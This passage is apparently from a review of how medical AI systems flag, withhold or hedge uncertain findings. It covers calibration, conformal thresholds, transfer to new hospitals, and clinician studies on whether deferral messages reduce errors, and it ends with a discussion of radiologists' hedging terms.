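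Their entropy limits also ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. If they used natural logarithms, in which entropy cannot exceed 0.693, even the lowest limit flagged only findings with probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73. The system would then have called a finding absent, without flagging it, when it had a 20% chance of being present. Under the penalties in the worked example, that answer has an average penalty of 10, ten times the penalty for a flag.

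Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) also found that withholding uncertain answers can make the remaining ones look worse. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients, with some models using both chest X-rays and patient records. The best standard model had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered everything, but averaged 0.705 over a range of stricter limits on uncertainty.

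The researchers blame poor calibration on rare conditions. The model's expected calibration error was 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because a perfectly calibrated model can also score badly on it. If one patient in ten has a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%, its calibration error is zero overall but 90 points among the patients who have the condition.

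The fall in AUROC may also be less harmful than it looks. When a condition is rare, nearly all the probabilities are below 0.5, so the cases with the highest entropy are also the ones most likely to have it. Handing those patients to a doctor leaves a group in which few people are ill and the model has little information for ranking them. Its AUROC falls even though the doctor is seeing the right patients. A better test would count the ill patients the system clears and then add up the costs.

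### Deleting a finding or flagging it

A system can delete a low-confidence sentence from its draft report instead of flagging it. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* tested deletion with ConRad, the method that trains a model to score its own sentences. The researchers removed every sentence below a given confidence score and measured precision, roughly the share of the remaining sentences that the radiologist's report supports.

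| Sentences kept | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 0.421 |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 0.471 |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 0.560 |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 0.642 |

Precision rose with each stricter limit, but the strictest left fewer than one sentence in a hundred. If precision is taken as the share of sentences that are supported, the full set contained about 2,660 supported sentences and the 53 left at the strictest limit contained about 34. The average GREEN score, which also penalises missing findings, fell from 0.262 to 0.097.

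Deletion at the middle limit of 8 would silently remove about 4,200 sentences, roughly 1,480 of which were supported. The researchers therefore recommend flagging, which leaves the same sentences in the report so that a radiologist can keep the good ones.

However, flags would not make this model's reports safe. At a limit of 8, a radiologist would have to check two-thirds of all sentences, and 44% of the unflagged ones would still lack support. Some of those are probably true findings that the original radiologist left out, but a reader who took the absence of a flag as approval would accept many errors. At a limit of 6, the flags are more efficient, since they mark 27% of the sentences and about 72% of those are unsupported, but more than half of the unflagged sentences are also unsupported.

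Before ConRad's training, the model's scores were nearly useless for either purpose. Keeping just the sentences it scored 10 removed more than three-quarters of the text but raised precision only from 0.425 to 0.447.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a set limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply one to medical summaries, including the short conclusions of radiology reports. CARE compares a summary with its source text and does not read images, but a system could flag findings by the same steps:

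1. Choose a limit. For example, at most 15% of reports may contain a wrong sentence without a flag.
2. Collect past reports and mark the wrong sentences in them.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the *n* reports still contain an unflagged error. Call this number *k*.
4. Use the threshold with the fewest flags for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than 15%.

With 350 past reports and a limit of 15%, *k*, the number of past reports with an unflagged error, can be at most 51, since 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. The extra 1 is added in case the next report contains an unflagged error. If that report is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its chance of containing an unflagged error is no more than 52 in 351. Stricter limits need more data. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 past reports, even if none contained an unflagged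 error.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new reports are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same population. The model's confidence scores don't have to be calibrated or even good, because poor scores lead to more flags rather than more unflagged errors. On two sets of clinical notes, CARE met the 15% limit by flagging about 14% of sentences when GPT-5-mini did the scoring. With Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, it had to flag every sentence.

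Bedi and colleagues also compared flags with refusals under the same limit. Across five kinds of summary, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. Methods that refused the whole summary when in doubt rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no errors. On the radiology summaries, CARE flagged 24% of sentences and caught 83% of the unsupported ones, but 5.7% of the summaries still had an unflagged error.

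The limit applies to the average over all patients. If 10% of a hospital's X-rays come from bedside machines, a 15% limit would allow unflagged errors in 60% of the bedside reports, as long as only 10% of the other reports had them. The breathless patient's report could be one of the bedside reports.

The guarantee also depends on who marks the errors. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 and checked its marking against two clinicians on a small sample. CARE also flags important sentences that a summary has left out. On notes of doctor-patient conversations, it missed 3.3% of these omissions when GPT-5 marked them and 21% when one clinician did, which is over the limit.

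A hospital would also need to ask whether the limit applies to the total risk over all cases or to the risk per answered case, a distinction Bai and Jin (2026) draw in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. Suppose a system receives 1,000 findings, answers 100 of them and flags 900. A 5% limit on total risk allows an average of 50 errors, so half of the answers could be wrong. A 5% limit per answered case allows only about five. The limit per answered case is the one that matters to a doctor reading an answer, and Bai and Jin recommend it when a system should release only low-risk cases.

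### Thresholds at a new hospital

Exchangeability fails when a system moves to a hospital with different scanners or patients. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly thresholds can carry over. The system in the study examines ultrasound images of thyroid lumps and recommends a needle biopsy, suggests that none is necessary, or passes the image to a radiologist. The researchers set its thresholds on one collection of images and then applied it unchanged to another.

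| | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images passed to a radiologist | 31% | 84% |

On the original collection, the system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 images of cancers. A hospital that bought it because of that result might find that its radiologists still had to read five out of every six images. The hospital could at least detect the jump in referrals on the first day by counting them, whereas it could measure accuracy and calibration only after it knew the right answers.

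The share of flagged answers can also be unexpectedly low. Aperstein and colleagues aimed to withhold no more than 25% of answers by default, but their classifier withheld 25% to 46% in the NIH collection and only 1% to 3% in MIMIC-CXR. A low rate may mean that the images suit the model, or that the model assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

A difference in how common a disease is can also spoil a threshold, even if the images look the same. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier where 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, and a new hospital uses it on a ward where 20% do. A patient with a stated probability of 0.015 falls below the 0.02 limit, so the system reports "no pneumothorax". To correct the probability, multiply its odds by the ratio of the odds of disease in the two places:

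(0.015/0.985) × (0.25/0.0526) ≈ 0.072

Odds of 0.072 correspond to a probability of about 0.067. The system should have flagged this finding, because clearing it has an expected loss of 3.4, compared with 1 for flagging it.

The usual remedy is to collect labelled cases at the new hospital and reset the thresholds. Bedi and colleagues say CARE needs this in every new setting. Bai and Jin extend their method to some shifts in the mix of cases, but not to changes in what a given image implies about disease.

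Developers can also train the threshold instead of setting it by hand. In *DEGRE*, Hong (2026) trains a small network to predict which answers are wrong, using the average confidence of several models and how much they disagree. Across 12 sets of medical images, a measure of error averaged over all levels of coverage was 68% lower than with a standard group of models. But a network trained to withhold answers using one hospital's images still needs testing on another's.

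### When to hand over the whole image

If someone sends a knee X-ray to a chest X-ray classifier, the classifier still returns a probability for every lung disease it covers. Some of these may be low enough to pass as confident "absent" answers. Flagging individual findings doesn't solve this, because none of the probabilities is meaningful. The system needs a separate check for the wrong body part, a corrupted file or an unreadable exposure, and should hand over the whole image if it detects one of these problems. A chest X-ray that cuts off the tips of the lungs needs only a flag on pneumothorax.

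Findings can also change each other's meaning. An effusion next to pneumonia may be infected and need draining, while an effusion from heart failure often clears with drugs that remove fluid. If the system reports the effusion and flags the possible pneumonia, both entries may be right, but the doctor can't choose a treatment from them. Nguyen and Hüllermeier's condition doesn't hold here, because the harm from an error depends on the combination of findings, and the system would need to know how likely they are to occur together. It could still report the effusion if it left the cause open.

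"Normal" is the clearest case of an answer that depends on every finding. If a system gave each of 85 abnormalities a 99.9% chance of being absent, and its errors were independent, there would still be an 8% chance that at least one was present. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a Danish team's test of a rule for this. A commercial tool scored 85 findings on each X-ray, and the highest score determined whether the whole image went to a radiologist.

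The team tested the rule on 1,961 patients, of whom 730 had X-rays with nothing clinically significant. When set to catch at least 98% of the abnormal X-rays, the tool correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of those 730, with stricter thresholds clearing fewer. At 98%, it would clear about 385 of them along with about 25 abnormal ones, so 6% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. The radiologists' reports had missed 158 abnormal X-rays, and more of those misses were critical. But when the researchers set the tool to miss as many as the radiologists did, its mistakes were more severe on average. Louis Plesner, who led the study, concluded that an automatic "normal" report needs higher sensitivity than a radiologist's.

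In breast screening, the main question is whether to recall the woman for more tests. With only one question to answer, flagging a finding is the same as handing over the whole image. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy built on this, developed by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Their AI model gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score based on the entropy for the most suspicious area. When uncertainty is low, the model alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram, as is standard in Dutch screening.

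The researchers applied the strategy to 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women, using half of them to set the thresholds and the other half to test the result.

| | Two radiologists | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The uncertainty score sorted the examinations well. The model's AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on examinations scored as certain and 0.87 on those scored as uncertain. Among the examinations scored as certain, the model would have missed only one cancer that the screening programme had found. It was an early cancer inside the milk ducts, and the two original radiologists had disagreed about it. In two other women, the model on its own would have missed an invasive cancer, but both mammograms went to radiologists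 because the uncertainty score was high.

These results come from examinations between 2003 and 2018, and no radiologist worked with the system. The randomised Swedish trial, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, is stronger evidence that AI can reduce reading. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a US publication on managed care, that the numbers probably do not apply directly to other countries. In the US, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI has less reading to save.

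The strategy would also leave the AI to make 19% of the recall decisions alone, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as the uncertain cases. The AI would make between four and five of the 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations, so reviewing them would add less than half a percentage point to the radiologists' workload. It would not help the women whom the AI had wrongly cleared, because no radiologist would see their mammograms.

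## Do clinicians make fewer errors when the AI flags what it left unanswered?

Flagging a finding as unanswered seems to do less harm than giving a wrong answer about it, but clinicians can still do worse with a flag than with no AI. In the most direct test so far, clinicians who saw a flag made better treatment decisions than those who saw a wrong prediction, but they left more disease untreated than when they worked alone. Experiments on wildlife photographs and mammograms had more encouraging results, but in both, the AI had only one question to answer per image.

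Most evaluations of flagging assume that people judge a flagged finding exactly as they would with no AI. Researchers take the AI's answers on the cases it would keep, add human readings collected separately for the cases it would pass on, and count the errors. In the hybrid strategy for Dutch mammograms that RSNA describes, for example, no radiologist saw the AI's output. Jabbour and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and New York University, tested the assumption in a study first posted in August 2025 and later revised.

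### Three questions about each patient

The experiment used the cases of 45 people admitted to one academic hospital in 2017 with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe breathlessness. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient can have any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses. The standard treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

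The 259 clinicians worked at hospitals in nine US states. For each patient, they read the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, rated the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100, and selected treatments. The AI, which combined the X-ray with clinical data, also scored each disease from 0 to 100.

The AI assessed each of 45 patients for three diseases, making 135 predictions. The researchers marked 28 of these to be withheld, about 25 of which were wrong. They included a few correct predictions because no real system would withhold only its errors. The 28 predictions concerned 23 patients, so a clinician reviewing one of these patients would usually see a flag on one disease and scores for the other two.

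Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. Three of the other six had at least one marked prediction. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either every score (125 people) or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked scores (134 people). The second group first had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

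### Fewer needless treatments, but no fewer missed diseases

These are the results for the 28 marked predictions only.

| | No AI | Predictions shown (mostly wrong) | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Diseases left untreated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Absent diseases treated (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
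| Diseases not diagnosed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent diseases diagnosed (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce untreated disease. The withheld predictions were wrong, so when a patient did have one of the diseases in question, the AI's score nearly always indicated that it was absent. Clinicians who saw this misleading score left 41% of these diseases untreated, compared with 42% for clinicians who saw only "the model defers to you", a message intended to be neutral.

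This is 11 more untreated diseases in every 100 than when clinicians worked alone, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The seven-point fall in overall treatment accuracy could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it is a poor guide to how patients would fare.

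The results for diagnosis are more favourable to flags. Diagnostic accuracy was the main outcome the researchers registered in advance, although their paper concentrates on treatment because treatment ultimately affects the patient. With the predictions withheld, diagnostic accuracy was 62%, almost the same as the 63% without AI. Clinicians made fewer false-positive diagnoses but missed more disease, although the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

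Withholding wrong predictions instead of showing them raised accuracy by five percentage points for treatment and nine for diagnosis, although the researchers tested each group only against the unaided baseline, not against the other. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical vision-language models, cites the experiment as evidence that deferral moves error without removing it, which seems too harsh.

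### The answers the AI still gave

The AI was right on 91% of the 107 predictions that the researchers never withheld. Clinicians treated these conditions correctly 76% of the time without the AI, 81% when they saw all its scores, and 83% when it deferred on other conditions. Flagging one condition therefore did not stop clinicians from using the AI's scores for the others.

Weighting the results by the number of predictions gives a rough estimate for all 135. Clinicians would make about 73% of treatment decisions correctly alone, 75% with every prediction shown, and 77% with partial answers. Partial answers gave the best overall result even though clinicians did worse on the flagged conditions than they did alone.

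Missed disease is a closer call. On the conditions the AI still answered, the share of disease left untreated fell from 15% without AI to 11% with partial answers, which could be chance. On the flagged conditions, it rose by 11 points. If a share *w* of all the disease is in flagged conditions, the two effects cancel when

11 × *w* = 4 × (1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 27%. If flagged conditions contain more of the disease than that, partial answers leave more patients untreated overall. The AI withheld 21% of its predictions in this experiment, but the share of disease among them could have been higher or lower. A system that flags mainly the findings it suspects but can't confirm would probably exceed 27%.

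### Why a flag might work like an all-clear

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent. A clinician who saw two scores and a message in place of the third might well assume the AI had found nothing. Every clinician who saw the message had passed the check on its meaning, but choosing the right option on a form is easy, and the researchers say they cannot be certain that people fully understood it.

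Their other suggestion is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the AI gives heart failure a score of 90 and defers on pneumonia, heart failure is the diagnosis on the screen. It also explains the breathlessness, so the clinician has less reason to look for another cause. The invented patient's doctor could make the same mistake by treating the obvious effusion and forgetting the possible pneumonia behind the heart.

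The survey form may also have contributed. Clinicians had to rate the likelihood of every disease, but they selected only the treatments they wanted to give. Anyone who skipped a deferred condition would leave its treatment unselected, which counted as a decision not to treat. That could be why diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely and treatment accuracy did not. It cannot be the whole explanation, because missed diagnoses also rose somewhat.

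On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of cases with marked predictions at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with every score shown, and 1.27 with predictions withheld. The differences are small, but they suggest that clinicians noticed the message that a prediction had been withheld and found the case harder as a result, although they still treated less.

### Clinicians who had used such tools before

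At the end of the survey, clinicians said whether they had ever used a clinical decision support tool in their practice. Those who had used one did better with flags.

| On the marked predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment, 181 new users | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Correct treatment, 78 experienced users | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Disease left untreated, new users | 30% | 43% | 43% |
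| Disease left untreated, experienced users | 35% | 38% | 37% |

This is weak evidence that a little practice solves the problem. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older, more often men and more often physicians. "Decision support" is a broad term, and most of the 78 experienced users used such tools rarely or only sometimes. The pattern also nearly disappears in the diagnoses, where flags raised the share of missed disease from 40% to 45% among experienced users and from 39% to 47% among new ones.

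The share of disease left untreated after a flag rose by 11 points among physicians, despite their longer training, and by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians also gained less from having wrong predictions withheld. Their treatment accuracy rose from 52% to 54%, while that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants rose from 48% to 61%, mainly because they gave fewer needless treatments.

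People's confidence in their own judgement may matter more than their training. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser either always gave advice or gave none on some randomly chosen decisions, and its advice was equally good in both versions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable followed more of the advice when the adviser sometimes gave none, whereas people who did not tended to follow less. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion takes effort, and that occasionally getting no advice gives people who already have an opinion a break from that effort.

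If the same happened in medicine, flags would make confident doctors more receptive to the AI's remaining answers and less confident doctors more wary. Jabbour and colleagues' results show no sign of this split. On the predictions everyone saw, accuracy was two points higher in the group with flags, both for physicians and clinicians with shorter training. But training is only a rough measure of how expert someone feels.

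### From a survey to a ward

The clinicians took a median of about 20 minutes to complete an online survey for a $50 gift card. No patient's life depended on their decisions, and no colleague or later test result could correct them. Each clinician saw only three patients with a flagged prediction, too few to learn what a flag means in practice. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might reduce the extra false negatives.

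The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system must rely on its own uncertainty estimates, and methods such as RadFlag and ConRad leave many confident errors unflagged while flagging many correct statements. Withholding would then prevent fewer errors and hide more useful answers than it did in this study. This affects the comparison between showing and withholding predictions more than the comparison between a flag and no AI, because the second comparison depends on how people react to the message.

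The clinicians all started with the patients they judged without AI help, so tiredness may have lowered their later accuracy. But their accuracy rose on the conditions the AI did score, which suggests that they were still paying attention.

The largest difference from radiology is the task. These clinicians were mostly hospital doctors choosing treatments with a full history, and the X-ray was one piece of evidence among many. The results apply more directly to a ward doctor who receives a partial report than to a radiologist who has to search the image. The message also gave no reason for the deferral. A ward doctor who reads that the lung tips are outside the image has much less reason to conclude that the lungs are clear.

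### Wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that flagging the images an AI left unanswered made people more accurate. People judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which might be far away, camouflaged or partly out of view. An AI system sorted the photographs and deferred on the roughly 1% where its score was least reliable.

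The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. They chose the photographs so that the AI's best guess was right for exactly half. Each photograph came with one of four messages, which varied in whether they mentioned the deferral and whether they gave the AI's guess.

| People's accuracy | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
|---|---|---|
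| Guess hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Guess shown | About 56.5% | About 59% |

The bottom row is based on averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. When they also saw the guess, the flag had almost no benefit.

The guess did more harm than good even though it was right half the time. On photographs that the AI got wrong, showing the guess without mentioning the deferral lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, which is below chance. On photographs that the AI got right, the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People already agreed with the AI on most of these, so the guess could improve fewer answers.

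Bondi and colleagues believe that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though the researchers did not measure how long anyone looked. The gain of 3.5 percentage points was modest, amounting to less than one extra correct answer per person over 20 photographs. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the researchers do not expect the results to hold across different tasks or levels of expertise.

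### Mammograms with an "uncertain" zone

The most favourable result in radiology comes from a study that Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented with Kim, Kim and Do at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how their system puts each mammogram in one of three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and a negative result is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the "uncertain" zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

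| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of "no cancer" readings that are correct. The article's summary line gives sensitivity with three zones as 93%, not 95%, with no explanation for the difference. Specificity, AUROC and the share of positive readings that were correct did not differ significantly from those of unaided reading.

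Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and Bahl says that larger reader studies are needed. The three sensitivities would fit 37, 44 and 57 correct readings out of 60 readings of cancers, though other totals are possible. If so, the advantage over standard AI is 13 readings. A small sample would also help explain how sensitivity could rise by 33 points without a significant change in the AUROC.

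Cancer must have been far more common in the test than in screening. If only one woman in a hundred had cancer, more than 99% of negative readings would be correct even if radiologists missed 38% of cancers. Without AI, 66.4% of negative readings were correct, which suggests that about half of the cases were cancers.

The unaided sensitivity of 61.7% is low, but readers have done worse on other test sets. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, found that four junior radiologists in Iran detected only 54.8% of cancers when reading alone. In one version of their system, the radiologist flagged uncertain cases and the AI decided them. Readers who miss this many cancers have a lot to gain from any accurate tool, whether the radiologist or the AI does the flagging.

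A little arithmetic suggests that the "uncertain" zone itself contributed little to the improvement in Bahl's study. Suppose that radiologists missed 38.3% of the cancers in that zone, as they did without AI, and caught every other cancer. To miss only 5% overall, they could have had at most

5% / 38.3% ≈ 13%

of the cancers in the uncertain zone. In that case, the whole improvement would come from mammograms where the system said its answer was reliable. Alternatively, the label made radiologists much better at reading uncertain mammograms, but nothing in Hall's account separates the two.

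The confident zones plausibly explain the effect. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this kind of system with data from mammogram readers. It concludes that an AI that settles only the most clearly positive and most clearly negative cases can improve radiologists' results even if it is no better than they are overall. Telling radiologists which positive results they could trust may have stopped them from dismissing correct ones.

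### Why the results differ

Jabbour's and Bondi's teams isolated the effect of a flag by comparing judgements with and without it on cases where the AI was unreliable. Bahl's team compared a whole system with standard AI and with no AI, so its result includes the benefit of knowing when the AI is right. The 95% sensitivity is therefore compatible with radiologists doing no better, or even slightly worse, on the mammograms marked uncertain. In a hospital, a partial answer would affect judgements both on the cases the AI flags and on those it answers.

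The same kind of message helped people looking for animals but led clinicians to miss more disease, which is harder to explain. The answers shown beside the flag may be responsible. In the wildlife experiment, participants had one question to consider, and "AI model deferred" was the only information the AI gave about the photograph. Clinicians usually saw the message next to scores for two other diseases, which offered a ready explanation for the patient's symptoms. Jabbour and colleagues also point out this difference. If it explains the results, flags are riskiest in the partial answers that radiology needs, such as when the AI answers eight of the ten questions an X-ray raises.

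The participants looking for animals also had to give an answer for every photograph, so they could not skip the flagged ones. Bondi and colleagues' main measure was accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals, as long as they report fewer that are not there. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy did not fall with flags for the same reason, since they missed more disease but reported less that was not there.

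An experiment could settle the question by flagging the same finding for two groups of readers and showing only one group the AI's answers on the rest of the image.

### What fallible readers do to the flagging rule

Under the earlier rule, with penalties of 50 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a flag, the system should flag findings with a probability of disease between 0.02 and 0.80 if readers never err. If readers miss 10% of disease, the upper limit falls to 0.40.

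Suppose that readers miss a share *m* of the disease in flagged findings. With *M*, *F* and *c* as the penalties for a miss, a false alarm and a flag, and *p* as the probability of disease, a flag costs on average

*c* + *mMp*

Reporting the finding as absent costs *Mp*, and reporting it as present costs *F*(1 − *p*). Flagging is the cheapest option when *p* lies between

*c* / [*M*(1 − *m*)] and (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + *mM*)

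The miss rates in this table are illustrative, as are the penalties.

| Disease missed after a flag | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.033 | 0.16 |

The upper limit falls quickly because findings near it are often real disease, which readers miss when they overlook flags. For example, the invented patient has a 0.4 probability of pneumonia. Reporting it as present causes an average harm of 3. Flagging it causes an average harm of 1 if readers never overlook flags, 3 if they overlook 10% of flags, and 5 if they overlook 20%. At 20%, the system should report pneumonia even though the patient probably doesn't have it, because needless antibiotics do less harm than untreated pneumonia.

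The relevant miss rate is the one for flagged findings, which is likely to be higher than a reader's average because people tend to struggle with the cases that are difficult for AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians working alone made correct treatment decisions 62% of the time on the marked conditions and 76% on the others. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians were less accurate on cases that the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI output. Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch mammogram study, said in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was uncertain.

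*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that systems using a method called learning to defer usually include an explicit model of how well the human expert performs. But if developers build that model from readings done without AI, it will leave out the effect of the flag itself. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, such a model would have predicted that clinicians would leave 31% of the disease untreated, but they left 42% untreated after a flag.

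Clinicians also raise false alarms. If they do so for a share *f* of the healthy findings that the system flags, the expected harm from a flag rises by *fF*(1 − *p*). At the clinicians' unaided rates of 31% for misses and 40% for false alarms, flagging is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.11. At their rates after a flag, 42% for misses and 41% for false alarms, it is never the best option.

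That calculation does not mean a hospital should switch its flags off. The 28 predictions were for unusually difficult cases, and the penalties are invented. More importantly, the rule assumes that the AI's probabilities are correct, but about 25 of the 28 predictions were wrong. Answering would have been far more harmful than the formula implies, which is why withholding those predictions improved the clinicians' accuracy despite their misses.

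When an image cuts off the lung tips, the system has to flag that it left the pneumothorax question unanswered, however often readers make mistakes. The only way to reduce the harm is therefore to make readers less likely to miss a pneumothorax after a flag. If 5% of these patients have one and each miss counts as 50 units of harm, lowering the miss rate from 42% to 10% would reduce the expected harm by 50 × 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.8 units per patient, almost as much as the flag itself adds.

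## How do hedged wording and confidence scores affect diagnosis and trust?

Unlike a flag, a hedge answers the question, but with less certainty. Doctors can use hedges and confidence scores to decide how much to trust a finding. But they disagree about what common hedging phrases mean, and they still follow some wrong AI answers that come with a confidence score. Showing uncertainty can also make doctors trust an AI system more, but this doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

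### Why radiologists hedge

Radiologists often hedge because the image leaves doubt. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists other motives too, including fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news. *The rules of actionable reporting* uses "hedging" only for evasive statements, as distinct from proper expressions of uncertainty. The two can look identical in a report. "Possible pneumonia" may mean that the shadow is ambiguous, or that the radiologist is fairly sure but wants protection in case the diagnosis is wrong.

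Some of the doubt in reports comes from the wording alone. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* examined reports on adults with suspected appendicitis, 15.5% of which were indeterminate. The researchers compared the wording with set thresholds of certainty, without looking at the scans again or adding information about the patients, and the share fell to 12.0%. More than a fifth of the indeterminate reports were no longer classed as indeterminate. The wording was still informative, because appendicitis was more common among patients whose reports expressed more certainty.

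An AI model may learn to hedge from radiologists who fear lawsuits. If it copies their phrases, some of its hedges will reflect their cautious writing habits rather than uncertainty about the image.

### What "possible" means to the reader

In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a cancer centre in São Paulo to place ten common terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). These are the average positions of seven of the terms.

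| Term | Radiologists | Referring doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.21 | 9.24 |
| Suspicious | 8.20 | 7.44 |
| Suggestive | 7.80 | 7.59 |
| Probably | 7.75 | 8.03 |
| Possible | 6.93 | 7.79 |
| Indeterminate | 4.54 | 4.91 |
| Unlikely | 2.66 | 2.85 |

Da Silva and colleagues describe the two groups' averages as similar, which is true for most terms, but the radiologists placed "suspicious" well above "possible" and the referring doctors placed it slightly below. Given the spread of the scores, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups on either word. When a radiologist at this hospital changes "possible" to "suspicious" to signal more concern, the average referring doctor might not notice any increase.

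Individuals differed much more than the averages suggest. Among radiologists alone, the placement of "possible" ranged from 2 to 9. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.35. These values may overstate the problem, because kappa in its usual form counts a disagreement of one place the same as a disagreement of seven.

Other surveys have found more agreement. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors at one academic institution to match 18 phrases to probabilities of under 10%, about 25%, about 50%, about 75% or over 90%. The two groups differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which radiologists matched to a higher probability. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?*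 describes broad agreement on ten terms for the likelihood that a cancer has spread.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because two groups can agree on average while their members disagree, and five broad categories hide differences that a ten-point scale reveals. A patient's care depends on one radiologist and one ward doctor, so disagreement between individuals matters more than agreement between group averages. Grant and colleagues also found that "most likely" and "diagnostic of" worked well for high probabilities, but that no phrase stood out as specific to a probability of 50% or less, such as a 10% chance of a pneumothorax.

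"Cannot exclude" is especially vague because it rules out only a probability of zero. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* gives the example of a simple 4 cm ovarian cyst in a woman past menopause. A radiologist could truthfully write that cancer "cannot be excluded", but assigning the cyst to category 2 of O-RADS, a standard scale for ovarian findings, would show the doctor how small the risk is. That category means "almost certainly benign", with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%.

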